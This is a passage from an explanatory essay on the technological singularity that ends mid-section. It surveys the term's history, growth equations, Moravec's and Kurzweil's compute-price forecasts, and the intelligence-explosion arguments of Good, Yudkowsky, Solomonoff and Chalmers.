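# Long-run trajectories of intelligence and the idea of a singularity

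## What "singularity" means, and the growth curves behind the word

The technological singularity is a hypothetical break in human history caused by greater-than-human intelligence or runaway technical growth. Writers on the future have argued for more than a century that intelligence grows ever faster, and many conclude that this growth is leading to such a break. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, cites Samuel Butler's 1863 newspaper article "Darwin among the Machines" as an early example of a related idea. Other writers expect the growth to level off, and some deny that intelligence is a single quantity with its own growth curve.

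The two sides in the debate over a singularity often misunderstand each other, because they use the word to mean different things and because growth curves with very different endings can look the same for a long time.

### Where the word comes from

Accounts of the singularity usually start with an obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue.

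People often credit the idea to von Neumann based on this passage, which is weak evidence. Ulam does not date the conversation or make clear who used the word, and he moves straight on to von Neumann's sense of humour. The preceding remark, which Ulam does put in quotation marks, has von Neumann wondering whether humanity might one day lose its curiosity about science. The passage does not mention thinking machines. In a letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) described his first draft as hasty and uncorrected, though he expected to have time for changes.

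In mathematics, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function has no limit, finite or infinite, and comes as close as you like to every possible value. A function that grows to infinity near a point has a different kind of singularity there, called a pole. It is unclear whether Ulam meant the technical term, but it fits a loss of predictability better than runaway growth.

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularized the word. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, dates the term to a 1983 opinion article by Vinge and treats Ulam's sentence as a related use. Vinge's 1993 essay, *Technological Singularity*, described a point "where our old models must be discarded". Vinge (2005) explained the choice of word in a later talk. He said that a singularity in mathematics is a place where some regularity is lost, though nothing there need become infinite, and that in physics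 it is a place where the rules profoundly change.

### Four uses of one word

In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted ideas about the singularity into three schools. The accelerating-change school, whose best-known member is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that advances in technology speed up further advances, along curves smooth enough to allow fairly precise forecasts. Vinge's event-horizon school holds that people cannot foresee what minds smarter than their own will do. Yudkowsky's own school, the intelligence explosion, builds on the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine better than humans at designing machines would design an even better one, in a loop that later writers call recursive self-improvement.

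Outside Yudkowsky's scheme, some people use "singularity" for the date at which a formula fitted to long records of population or output gives infinity. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, estimated that date as 2052, plus or minus ten years.

Yudkowsky complained that people combine his three schools into one. The schools support one another in their modest forms but conflict in their strong forms. For example, extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099 assumes that progress keeps its old pace after machines pass human intelligence. An intelligence explosion would end that pace, and if Vinge is right about foresight, nobody should be making forecasts for 2099 at all.

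What counts as evidence also depends on which meaning is used. A long record of rising output is evidence about accelerating change and calculated dates. Sandberg thinks such a record probably can't support or refute the intelligence explosion or the limit on foresight. A loop that starts only when machines can design machines would leave no trace in earlier centuries.

Sandberg counted nine meanings of "singularity", including a shift to a new form of social or biological organisation, a crisis set off by growing complexity, and the inflexion point, where growth begins to slow. Yudkowsky criticised the inflexion-point definition because it makes no claim about what follows from reaching that point. Chalmers grades the uses of the word by strictness. In a loose sense, it covers any ever-faster change with unpredictable results, while in a very strict sense it means speed and intelligence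 going to infinity. He settles on a moderate sense, Good's intelligence explosion, which doesn't require either to become infinite.

### One equation, several kinds of growth

Behind many of the quantitative arguments stands one equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

A is whatever is growing, such as computing power, population or the capability of an AI system. The left-hand side is the speed of that growth, k sets the overall pace, and the growth exponent p determines how strongly the current level of A affects its growth. If A doubles, the speed of growth is multiplied by 2^p.

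Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, goes through the cases (he writes the exponent as r). When p = 0, the speed of growth doesn't depend on the level, so A grows linearly, by the same amount every year. When p is between 0 and 1, A grows faster than linearly but slower than exponentially. For example, when p = ½, A grows roughly with the square of the elapsed time. When p = 1, the speed is proportional to the level, so A grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year, and its doubling time stays constant.

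When p is greater than 1, the percentage growth rate rises as A rises, so growth is super-exponential. In this equation, super-exponential growth is always hyperbolic, meaning that A reaches infinity at a finite date. That date is called the finite-time singularity.

For example, suppose two quantities start at A = 1 with k = 0.1 per year, so both begin by growing at 10% a year. For p = 1, the solution is A = e^(0.1t). For p = 2, dividing both sides by A² and integrating over time gives 1 − 1/A = 0.1t, so A = 1/(1 − 0.1t).

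| Year | p = 1 (exponential) | p = 2 (hyperbolic) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.72 | infinite |

The exponential and the hyperbola still look similar after five years, but then the hyperbola rises much faster. The exponential takes 6.9 years for every doubling. The hyperbola takes 5 years for its first doubling, 2.5 for its second and 1.25 for its third. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into exactly 10 years, and the curve grows without bound as it approaches that point.

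The equation reaches infinity in finite time for any p above 1. From the same start, this takes 10/(p − 1) years, which is 5 years for p = 3 and 100 years for p = 1.1. After a decade, the p = 1.1 curve is at 2.87 and the plain exponential is at 2.72, so the two are hard to tell apart with rough measurements, even though the exponential never reaches infinity in finite time.

In this equation, a rising percentage growth rate always means a singularity, but Ord points out that this is a quirk of the equation. The solution to dA/dt = A log A, for example, is a double exponential, a curve whose exponent itself grows exponentially. Its doublings get shorter, but only roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The sum of that series grows without limit, so A never becomes infinite. The general test is to add up the time each small step upwards takes as A rises to infinity. If the total is finite, there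 is a singularity.

A quantity that grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after would be growing super-exponentially, but if the pattern held, it would still be finite on every future date. Ord concedes that with smooth equations like these, the gap between exponential growth and a singularity is narrow. He argues that the gap becomes much wider once a model includes the generation time, which is how long an improvement takes to go round the feedback loop and start contributing to the next one.

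### Growth with a ceiling

The logistic curve adds a brake to the exponential:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

K is the ceiling. With k still at 0.1, A still starting at 1, and K set at 100, the first term initially adds 0.1 a year and the braking term subtracts only 0.001. At A = 50 the braking term cancels half of the first term, and at A = 100 it cancels all of it.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 100 |
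|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.65 | 1.64 |
| 10 | 2.72 | 2.67 |
| 20 | 7.39 | 6.95 |
| 30 | 20.1 | 16.9 |
| 46 | 99.5 | 50.1 |
| 100 | 22,026 | 99.6 |

The curves stay within 2% of each other for the first decade, and in practice they are even harder to tell apart because an observer has to estimate k from the same data. An exponential that grows at 9.83% a year instead of 10% stays within about 0.2% of the logistic curve throughout the decade, and few historical records are that precise. The ceiling is also hard to infer from the early data, since raising it from 100 to 1,000 only changes the year-10 value from 2.67 to 2.71.

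A close exponential fit to past growth is no evidence that the growth will reach any particular level. Those who reply that every exponential turns out to be the early part of an S-curve may well be right, but they can't work out from the fit when the curve will bend, and growth might continue by another factor of a million first.

### What happens at the date

Almost nobody who uses hyperbolic formulas expects anything to become infinite. Sandberg lists "infinite progress" as one meaning of "singularity" but says that few people, if any, find it plausible. His one possible exception is the physicist Frank Tipler's theory about the last moments of a collapsing universe. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes in infinite progress. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) expects growth to look vertical before the middle of the century, but with rates that "will still be finite",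 and his epilogue calls even the universe's capacity for intelligence "decidedly finite". Chalmers explains that the accepted laws of physics, or even just a finite supply of energy, would keep speed and intelligence from multiplying forever.

In the worked example, the p = 2 curve climbs from 1,000 to 1,000,000 in under four days and reaches infinity about five minutes later. Factories and experiments do not run at that speed, so something the equation leaves out must limit growth well before year 10.

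The date therefore marks a point by which the formula must have failed. Sandberg compares it with the singularities in Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, which show the limits of those theories. The p = 2 curve can also be given a ceiling of 100, so that dA/dt = 0.1A²(1 − A/100), to show what failure can look like. A then passes 2 just after year 5 and reaches 10 a little after year 9, much as it does without the ceiling. In year 10, where the bare formula gives infinity, A is about 28, and by year 11 it has flattened out just below 100. The date is still a decent guide to when the old pattern ends, even though A never becomes infinite. Johansen and Sornette similarly read their 2052 as a blurred transition to a different kind of behaviour, which humanity may already have entered.

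The next pattern could be a plateau, plain exponential growth or a collapse, and a calculated date can't be used to predict which. The calculation also isn't evidence that intelligent machines play any part in the change.

Some economists go further and reject the equation because it produces an infinity. In one version of the argument that Sandberg quotes, p cannot be above 1 because infinite knowledge in a finite time is impossible. It cannot be below 1 either, because knowledge would then have started from nothing at a definite moment in the past, which they also rule out. That leaves p = 1, which means exponential growth. Sandberg answers that this argument requires a highly simplified model to hold for all time, and that a better test is how well the model fits the past and present. He seems to be right, since an exponential also exceeds every physical limit if it runs long enough, and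 economists do not reject it for that reason. Ord adds that a hyperbola might hold only briefly and still be the best description of growth across many orders of magnitude, because so much of the growth happens in so little time.

One harmless way for a real measurement to reach infinity is through the choice of unit. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, which becomes infinite if a machine stops making mistakes, even though the machine's success rate has only reached 100%.

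Change can also be drastic without a singular curve. Ord points out that if AI only made research run ten times faster along its existing path, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress. The plain exponential in the first table would then reach 22,026 by year 10.

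## Kurzweil and Moravec: intelligence projected from the price of computing

The accelerating-change school bases its forecasts on two claims. One is that machine intelligence improves roughly in step with the computing power researchers can afford. The other is that computing has become cheaper along a regular curve for more than a century, through several complete changes of hardware. If both are true, anyone who can estimate the computing power of a human brain can work out when a cheap machine will match it. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this in 1998, and Kurzweil built a much larger theory around a similar calculation.

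### Why hardware might set the pace

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) took his evidence for the first claim from thirty years of computer vision. With 1 MIPS (million instructions per second), a program could track a white line in live video. With 100 MIPS it could follow a road, and with 1,000 it could build a coarse three-dimensional picture of its surroundings. Text recognition also improved with computing power. On the 10-MIPS computers of the late 1980s, programmers built detectors for parts of letters by hand, but once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

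An obvious objection in 1998 was that AI had made little progress despite fifty years of faster computers. Moravec replied that AI researchers had missed most of the gains. Computers became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the number of AI groups grew and they bought cheaper machines, so a typical AI program still ran on about 1 MIPS. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and drive across the country.

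The orthodox view in the 1970s was that progress in AI was limited by a lack of ideas. Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI, thought existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, jokingly "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

In a 1998 exchange hosted by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the economist Robin Hanson questioned Moravec's account of how faster hardware drives progress. If progress depends on the median researcher's computer, Hanson pointed out, a funder could speed it up by firing nearly everyone and giving the rest supercomputers. That would be a strange policy, so hardware can't be the only thing that matters. Moravec's best example of a field that did get large computers is chess, where he credits progress to "a handful of good ideas" along with a ten-million-fold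 increase in the number of move sequences a machine could explore. But raw search helps more in chess than in most tasks. It seems safer to claim only that many ideas can't work, or be tested, until hardware is fast enough to run them.

### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec based his estimate of how much hardware a mind needs on the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because it does a job that robots also do. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

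This estimate is the computing power needed to do the brain's job with efficient programs. Simulating its individual cells would take more. The estimate allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which Moravec concedes is probably too few to simulate one. He assumes that a program can do the work of thousands of neurons at a time, as vision programs do for the retina, and that the rest of the brain is no harder to replace than the retina.

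The scaling from retina to brain is also uncertain. Moravec gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so by neuron count the brain is only 1,000 times larger. Using that ratio instead of volume would lower the estimate a hundredfold, to 1 million MIPS. Volume may be the better guide, since much of the brain's bulk is wiring between cells, but we can't tell from the retina alone which measure is right.

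Moravec offers two checks on his figure for the brain's computing power. The first uses IBM's Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions a second when it beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so matching Deep Blue would take roughly 3 million MIPS, or 1/30 of his figure for the brain. Moravec finds it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, but he has no independent measurement of that efficiency, so the check is weak. The second check compares memory with speed. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte per MIPS, which is also the usual ratio in computers.

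Moravec then estimated when his target of 100 million MIPS would be available for about $1,000. He used that price because, although supercomputers were already within a factor of a hundred of the target, nobody would spend tens of millions of dollars on a machine to do what any person can do. The 500 MIPS available to an AI program in 1998 had to double between 17 and 18 times to reach the target. Doubling every year, the pace he saw in the late 1990s, would take until about 2016. The 18-month doublings of the 1980s would take until 2024, and the two-year doublings of the early postwar decades until 2033. Moravec predicted the 2020s, with home computers reaching that power before 2030.

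### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is meant to explain why the price curve exists and why it should continue. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that an evolutionary process speeds up through positive feedback, because it uses the methods produced at one stage to create the next. For example, engineers use existing computers to design new ones. As computing becomes more cost-effective, people also invest more in improving it, which adds a second layer of growth. He applies the law to biological evolution as well as technology, and supports that wider claim with charts of historical milestones.

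Kurzweil's main evidence is a plot of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, showing how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, in constant dollars. Moore's law covers only the last part, integrated circuits. The earlier hardware began with the electromechanical machines of the 1890 US census, followed by electrical relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. Kurzweil says that each kind of hardware follows its own S-curve, which levels off as the method reaches its limits. Another kind then takes over, and he argues that the successive S-curves add up to continuing exponential growth.

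The economist William Nordhaus, in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, estimated that computer performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since people calculated by hand. He also found a major break in the trend around the Second World War. Kurzweil instead describes a smooth acceleration, with doubling times falling from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years until 1966 and one year by 2001. Steady acceleration supports predicting further acceleration, but a single break might reflect a one-time change, the arrival of electronics.

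Past replacements of one computing technology by another don't guarantee the next one. Kurzweil expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes, to take over. He accepts that growth usually stops when resources run out, as it does for rabbits in a new habitat. But he thinks the resources of technological evolution are "relatively unbounded", because each stage provides better tools and people keep finding new options. In his models, physical limits don't constrain growth in this century.

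Moravec had a more concrete answer. In the mid-1970s, experienced engineers published detailed reasons why chips could not shrink much further: the features were nearly as small as the wavelength of the light used to make them, heat was building up, and wires were interfering with each other. Within a few years chips were improving faster than before. Research laboratories already had solutions, and the industry paid to develop them once it needed them. According to *Singularity review repost* (2012), Gordon Moore also noted that the industry had never planned more than two or three generations ahead. The lack of a visible successor to current chip technology is therefore weak evidence that none will come.

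It is still some evidence, and the record of failed warnings comes from a technology that people study because it kept improving. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* accuses Kurzweil of cherry-picking because he doesn't mention the many technologies that have broken his law. Airliners, for example, fly no faster than in the 1960s. In 2001 Kurzweil applied the law to "all of technology", but *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) gives a narrower version, in which information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next easier to design. That version is easier to defend, but it covers less of what he wants to predict.

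### The double exponential

Kurzweil set out the mathematics in an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, called *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). Let V be the computing speed that a dollar buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge accumulates at a speed proportional to V:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V, so dW/dt = c₁c₂W

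This is the p = 1 case, ordinary exponential growth. To get something faster, he adds spending on computation, N, which grows exponentially by itself: N = c₃e^(c₄t). Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to N times V, and the solution is a double exponential:

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)]

The second layer of growth comes entirely from rising spending. If spending levels off, N becomes a constant and the model reduces to an ordinary exponential. The first layer also has a weakness, because the model assumes that a unit of computing always yields the same amount of new knowledge, even after people have made the easy discoveries.

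In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, Kurzweil discussed whether to go further and use equations that reach infinity. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, had worked through the cases where the growth exponent is above 1, surprised at first that "merely setting it to 2 produced a singularity". As Ord recounts, Kurzweil thought an equation that gives a double exponential more plausible:

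dA/dt = kA log A

Taking logarithms shows why this never reaches infinity. If L = log A, then dL/dt = (dA/dt)/A, so the equation becomes dL/dt = kL. L therefore grows exponentially and stays finite at every date, and so does A = e^L.

If k is 0.1 per year and A starts at 2.72, then log A starts at 1 and initial growth is 10% a year. A reaches 15 after ten years, about 1,600 after twenty and about 530 million after thirty. An ordinary exponential with the same starting value and initial growth rate reaches 55 after thirty years.

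Moravec showed that a small change to this kind of model produces a singularity. He used the slightly different equation dx/dt = x(1 + log x), which also gives a double exponential. When he squared the factor (1 + log x), the solution became infinite at t = 1.

Kurzweil justifies the logarithm by arguing that each member's benefit from a network of n people grows with log n, so the network as a whole is worth n log n. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had proposed n², which Kurzweil considers overstated because doubling the size of the internet doesn't double its value to him. If knowledge grew in proportion to Metcalfe's n², p would equal 2 and the model would produce a finite-time singularity. Whether Kurzweil's model has a singularity therefore depends on a judgement about how much people gain from larger networks.

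His other reason was that he could not see how "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing" could come from a finite world, but a double exponential would outgrow a finite world too. His argument from the data, that computing already showed double-exponential growth, is better.

### What a dollar buys

Kurzweil fitted the twentieth-century data with a formula, which appears in both the 2001 essay and the 2005 appendix:

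calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The doubling time in this formula shrinks from about four years in 1900 to 14 months in 2001 and 11 months in 2023. By this formula, computing per dollar should have grown about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023.

Kurzweil reports in the 2024 book that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as it had in 2005, after adjusting for inflation. The formula gives a gain about 20 times larger. He now puts the doubling time at about sixteen months and describes his chart, which runs from 1939 to 2023, as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale. A straight line on that scale means ordinary exponential growth. By Kurzweil's own numbers, the price of computing has kept falling fast since 2005, but the fall has not sped up as the double exponential requires.

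Other measurements show much slower growth. Using data up to 2017, the forecasting research group AI Impacts found in *Recent trend in the cost of computing* that the cheapest hardware was improving tenfold every 10 to 16 years. Over the previous 25 years, it had improved tenfold every four years, close to Kurzweil's sixteen-month doublings.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from what counts as a calculation. AI Impacts counted arithmetic at one fixed level of precision (single precision), while Kurzweil tracks the best price-performance achieved. Chip makers can make a chip do more operations per second by making each one less precise. The LessWrong post *Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* lists Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, at 1,979 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 3,958 trillion with 8-bit numbers. Less precise arithmetic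 is a fair measure for AI, because neural networks tolerate it well. But designers can halve the number of bits only a few more times before reaching a single bit, so this part of the improvement can't continue for long.

The same table shows that $1,000 at 2023 prices bought between about 5 × 10^13 and 1.3 × 10^14 operations per second. This roughly matches Moravec's 10^14, well before 2030, if one counts an 8-bit operation as an instruction and ignores the cost of the rest of the computer. Kurzweil's 2005 appendix projected that $1,000 would buy 10^16 in 2023, about 80 times too high even for the most favourable chip.

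### How much difference the brain estimate makes

Unlike Moravec, Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by counting connections. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. In 2005 he used 10^16 for reproducing what the brain's regions do, and 10^19 for simulating every neuron and connection in detail. Bostrom (1998) compared several estimates of the brain's processing power in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, as part of a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the 21st century.

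Kurzweil's reply to the spread is that even errors of several orders of magnitude move the date by "a relatively small number of years". On his own formula that is right:

| Basis of the estimate | Calculations per second | Year in which $1,000 buys it, on Kurzweil's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec's retina, scaled by neuron count | 10^12 | 2010 |
| Moravec's retina, scaled by volume | 10^14 | 2017 |
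| Kurzweil, function of brain regions | 10^16 | 2023 |
| Kurzweil, every neuron and connection | 10^19 | 2032 |

The strength of the reply depends on the growth rate. Going from 10^16 to 10^19 takes less than nine years on the formula, about 13 years with a doubling every sixteen months, and 30 to 48 years at the pace AI Impacts measured. We can't tell from these figures which level of detail intelligence requires.

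### How Kurzweil gets 2029 and 2045

Since 1999, Kurzweil has predicted that by 2029 a machine will pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges hold text conversations with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. The hardware part of his argument is that computing power equal to a brain's becomes cheap in the 2020s. The shortfall in price-performance does little to weaken this argument, because a laboratory can spend more than $1,000 on its computers. Three H100 chips, which together cost roughly $92,000 in 2023, exceed 10^16 low-precision operations per second.

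Software is the harder part. Kurzweil agrees with his critics that brain-level hardware is "necessary but not sufficient". In 2001, his main answer to the software problem was that researchers could copy the brain's design, first by scanning thin slices of frozen brains and later by sending billions of blood-cell-sized robots through the capillaries of living ones. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, which reconstructs the argument of the 2005 book, he expected the software in time because the resolution of brain scans and the size of brain databases were both doubling about every year.

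AI Impacts objects that Kurzweil never measures software progress in years or compares it with hardware progress, so his argument doesn't show that the software and hardware will be ready at the same time. More data about the brain also doesn't necessarily bring a proportional gain in understanding. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen argued that progress gets harder as understanding deepens.

By 2024, Kurzweil was supporting his forecast for 2029 mostly with the progress of language models such as GPT-4 and Gemini, which learn from large amounts of text and don't copy a scanned brain. This weakens his earlier account of where the software would come from, but it fits the broader claim that cheap computing makes learning systems work. Moravec came closer to the method in 1998, when he expected large computers at a factory to process huge training sets and the results to be copied into many smaller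 machines.

Kurzweil derives his 2045 date for the singularity by comparing machines with all human brains combined. Ten billion brains at 10^16 calculations per second each total 10^26. AI Impacts reports that he expects $1,000 to buy about 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s, when the world would be spending a trillion dollars a year on computation. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so each year's new computers would add 10^26 calculations per second, matching all human brains combined. He doesn't call this the singularity because he thinks the expansion of intelligence would not yet be profound enough. He places the singularity in the mid-2040s, when he expects $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second and each year's new machines to be a billion times as powerful as all human brains.

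AI Impacts asks why the singularity should wait until machines exceed all human brains by a factor of a billion, when matching them would already seem disruptive. Kurzweil's choice of threshold largely determines the date. With spending held at a trillion dollars a year, his formula gives 2026 as the year machines match all human brains, 2042 as the year they exceed them by a factor of a million, 2049 for a billion and 2055 for a trillion. In the 2005 appendix, $1,000 buys 10^26 calculations per second around 2049, a few years later than in the main text.

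The slower growth since 2005 matters much more for the 2045 date than for 2029. If the computing power that $1,000 buys doubled every sixteen months from the best chip price of 2023, it would reach 10^26 calculations per second in about 2076. A factor of a million would come in about 2062. Faster growth in spending or a return to shorter doubling times would bring both dates forward. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil keeps 2045 and says that events are on schedule, but the doubling time he gives there no longer leads to that date by his 2005 method.

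### Merging with the machines

In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil predicts that in the 2030s people will connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain he associates with abstract thought, to artificial neurons in the cloud. The artificial part of each mind would soon have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, and by 2045 minds would have expanded "many millions-fold". He calls this merger the singularity and places it within a longer scheme of cosmic epochs. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes a larger figure from him for 2045, a billionfold increase in effective intelligence.

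Kurzweil also invokes merger to answer the fear that machines will displace people. He argues that if AI extends human minds, it won't compete with them, and the resulting civilisation will still be human. He adds that people who can't comprehend the change today will be able to adapt, because their own thinking will improve as it happens.

The price of computing gives this prediction very little support. Cheaper chips would help engineers design brain interfaces, but safe connections to billions of living neurons also need surgery, materials and clinical trials, which don't advance at computing's sixteen-month doubling rate. Someone could accept Kurzweil's whole price curve and still expect the new intelligence to run in data centres, separate from anyone's brain.

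## Good and his successors: machines that design better machines

Kurzweil and Moravec asked when machines would match the human brain. The intelligence-explosion school focuses more on what happens next, when machines take over designing machines.

### Good's argument and its missing premise

The idea that thinking machines might quickly overtake people is older than Good's paper. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes Alan Turing's remark from 1951 that such machines would "not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Good, who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, described a mechanism. The argument of Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, goes as follows:

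1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

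The weak point is the step from line 3 to line 4. Chalmers spells out part of it. If people designed the first such machine, and it is a better designer than they are, it can design a machine more intelligent than any they could make, and therefore more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor, so every machine is more intelligent than the one before, but the total gain could still be very small.

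Suppose we could measure intelligence on a scale, and the first machine designs a successor that is 10% more intelligent. If every later machine also manages 10%, the 25th successor is nearly 11 times as intelligent as the original. If each gain is only half the size of the one before (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), the machines keep improving forever but never become more than about 21% more intelligent than the original. Gains could also stay at 10% but take longer each time. If the first takes a year and each later one takes twice as long as the one before, ten generations take 1,023 years.

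Good's conclusion therefore needs a premise he never states, that each improvement makes the next one at least as achievable. Even that premise guarantees only exponential growth. For the growth rate to increase, each improvement has to make the next one larger or quicker.

Good came closest to defending this premise in a reply to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost. That would be a very large return on the extra spending, and he gave no calculation to support it.

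Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date but more accurate about the design. He expected a vast artificial neural network that would learn from reinforcement.

Computer chess gives a reason to doubt the missing premise. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy points out that the best programs' ratings rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and algorithmic efficiency grew exponentially. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a critique by the philosopher David Thorstad extends the point to problems such as protein folding and weather prediction. But whether progress in chess looks linear depends on the measure. Every extra 400 rating points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a linear rise in rating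 is an exponential rise in odds.

### Doublings that take half as long each time

The simplest numerical version of the loop appeared on the Extropians mailing list in 1996, where Hanson (1996) quoted it from Yudkowsky in order to question it. Computing power doubles every two years while people do the research. Once the researchers are programs, Yudkowsky argued, it doubles every two *subjective* years. After one doubling the programs think twice as fast, so they do the next two years of work in one calendar year, and the two years after that in six months. The total time is

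2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years,

and at the end of it computing power is infinite. This is growth with p = 2. If the researchers sped up continuously, without waiting for each doubling to finish, infinity would come even sooner, after about 2.9 years.

Hanson objected that computing power isn't the same as being smart, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument for the doublings. Yudkowsky (1998) later said he had meant the series to illustrate positive feedback, not to describe a plausible situation. He agreed that nothing justified extending the doubling time forever, or assuming that AIs would have the same doubling time as human researchers. But he also called the projection "pessimistic", because it counted faster thinking but not better thinking. Chalmers distinguishes the two, calling growth in speed alone a "speed explosion".

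People often associate this kind of series with the AI theorist Ray Solomonoff, but his model is different because somebody has to pay for the machines. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, let c be the size of the computer-science community, human and artificial together, with the human community counted as 1. He let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and R the yearly spending on artificial researchers. At R = 1, a year's spending at starting prices would buy machines equal to the whole human community. His two equations are:

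dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The first adds researchers as fast as the money can buy them. The second makes the growth rate of computing per dollar proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set A at 0.173, so that the human community alone would double computing per dollar every four years. Together the equations give

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once c is large, the c² term dominates and growth is again close to p = 2. With any positive spending, the community becomes infinite at a finite date. Solomonoff gives the wait until that date as 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01 (solving his equation exactly makes each about a tenth of a year shorter). Cutting spending to a hundredth therefore makes the wait less than five times as long.

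He preferred the middle case. In 1985 he guessed that hardware equal to one human brain cost $10 million, so ten thousand machines would cost $100 billion. If the price halved every four years, they would cost about $100 million after forty years, and spending $10 million a year from then on gives R = 0.1.

| Year | Size of the community (c) | Computing per dollar (x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
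| 5 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| 8 | 3.8 | 13 |
| 10 | 11.6 | 116 |
| 10.9 | 118 | 12,000 |

Solomonoff remarked that "infinity is a bit high", but he still thought growth by a factor of at least 100 was very likely within the 11 years. In his equations, that growth requires computing to become about 100 times cheaper in the final 11 months, which would have taken nearly 27 years at the old pace. This part of the model looks the least believable, because new chips need new factories.

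The constant A supplies the premise missing from Good's argument. Because A never changes, a given number of researchers always produces the same percentage improvement, however advanced the technology already is. Solomonoff acknowledged that for undiscovered technologies, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

### Chalmers: from human-level AI to far beyond it

Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into a formal argument. He writes AI for human-level artificial intelligence, AI+ for intelligence above the human level, and AI++ for intelligence far above it, or superintelligence. His premises are that there will be AI before long, that AI+ will follow soon after, and that AI++ will follow soon after that. Each premise holds "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their abilities to build better ones. Defeaters include disasters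 such as nuclear war, a lack of interest in building such machines, and deliberate efforts to prevent them.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people reach human-level AI. If they use a method they can extend, such as programming or machine learning, extending it should take them past the human level. Copying a human brain in software is harder to extend, because a perfect copy is no smarter than the original.

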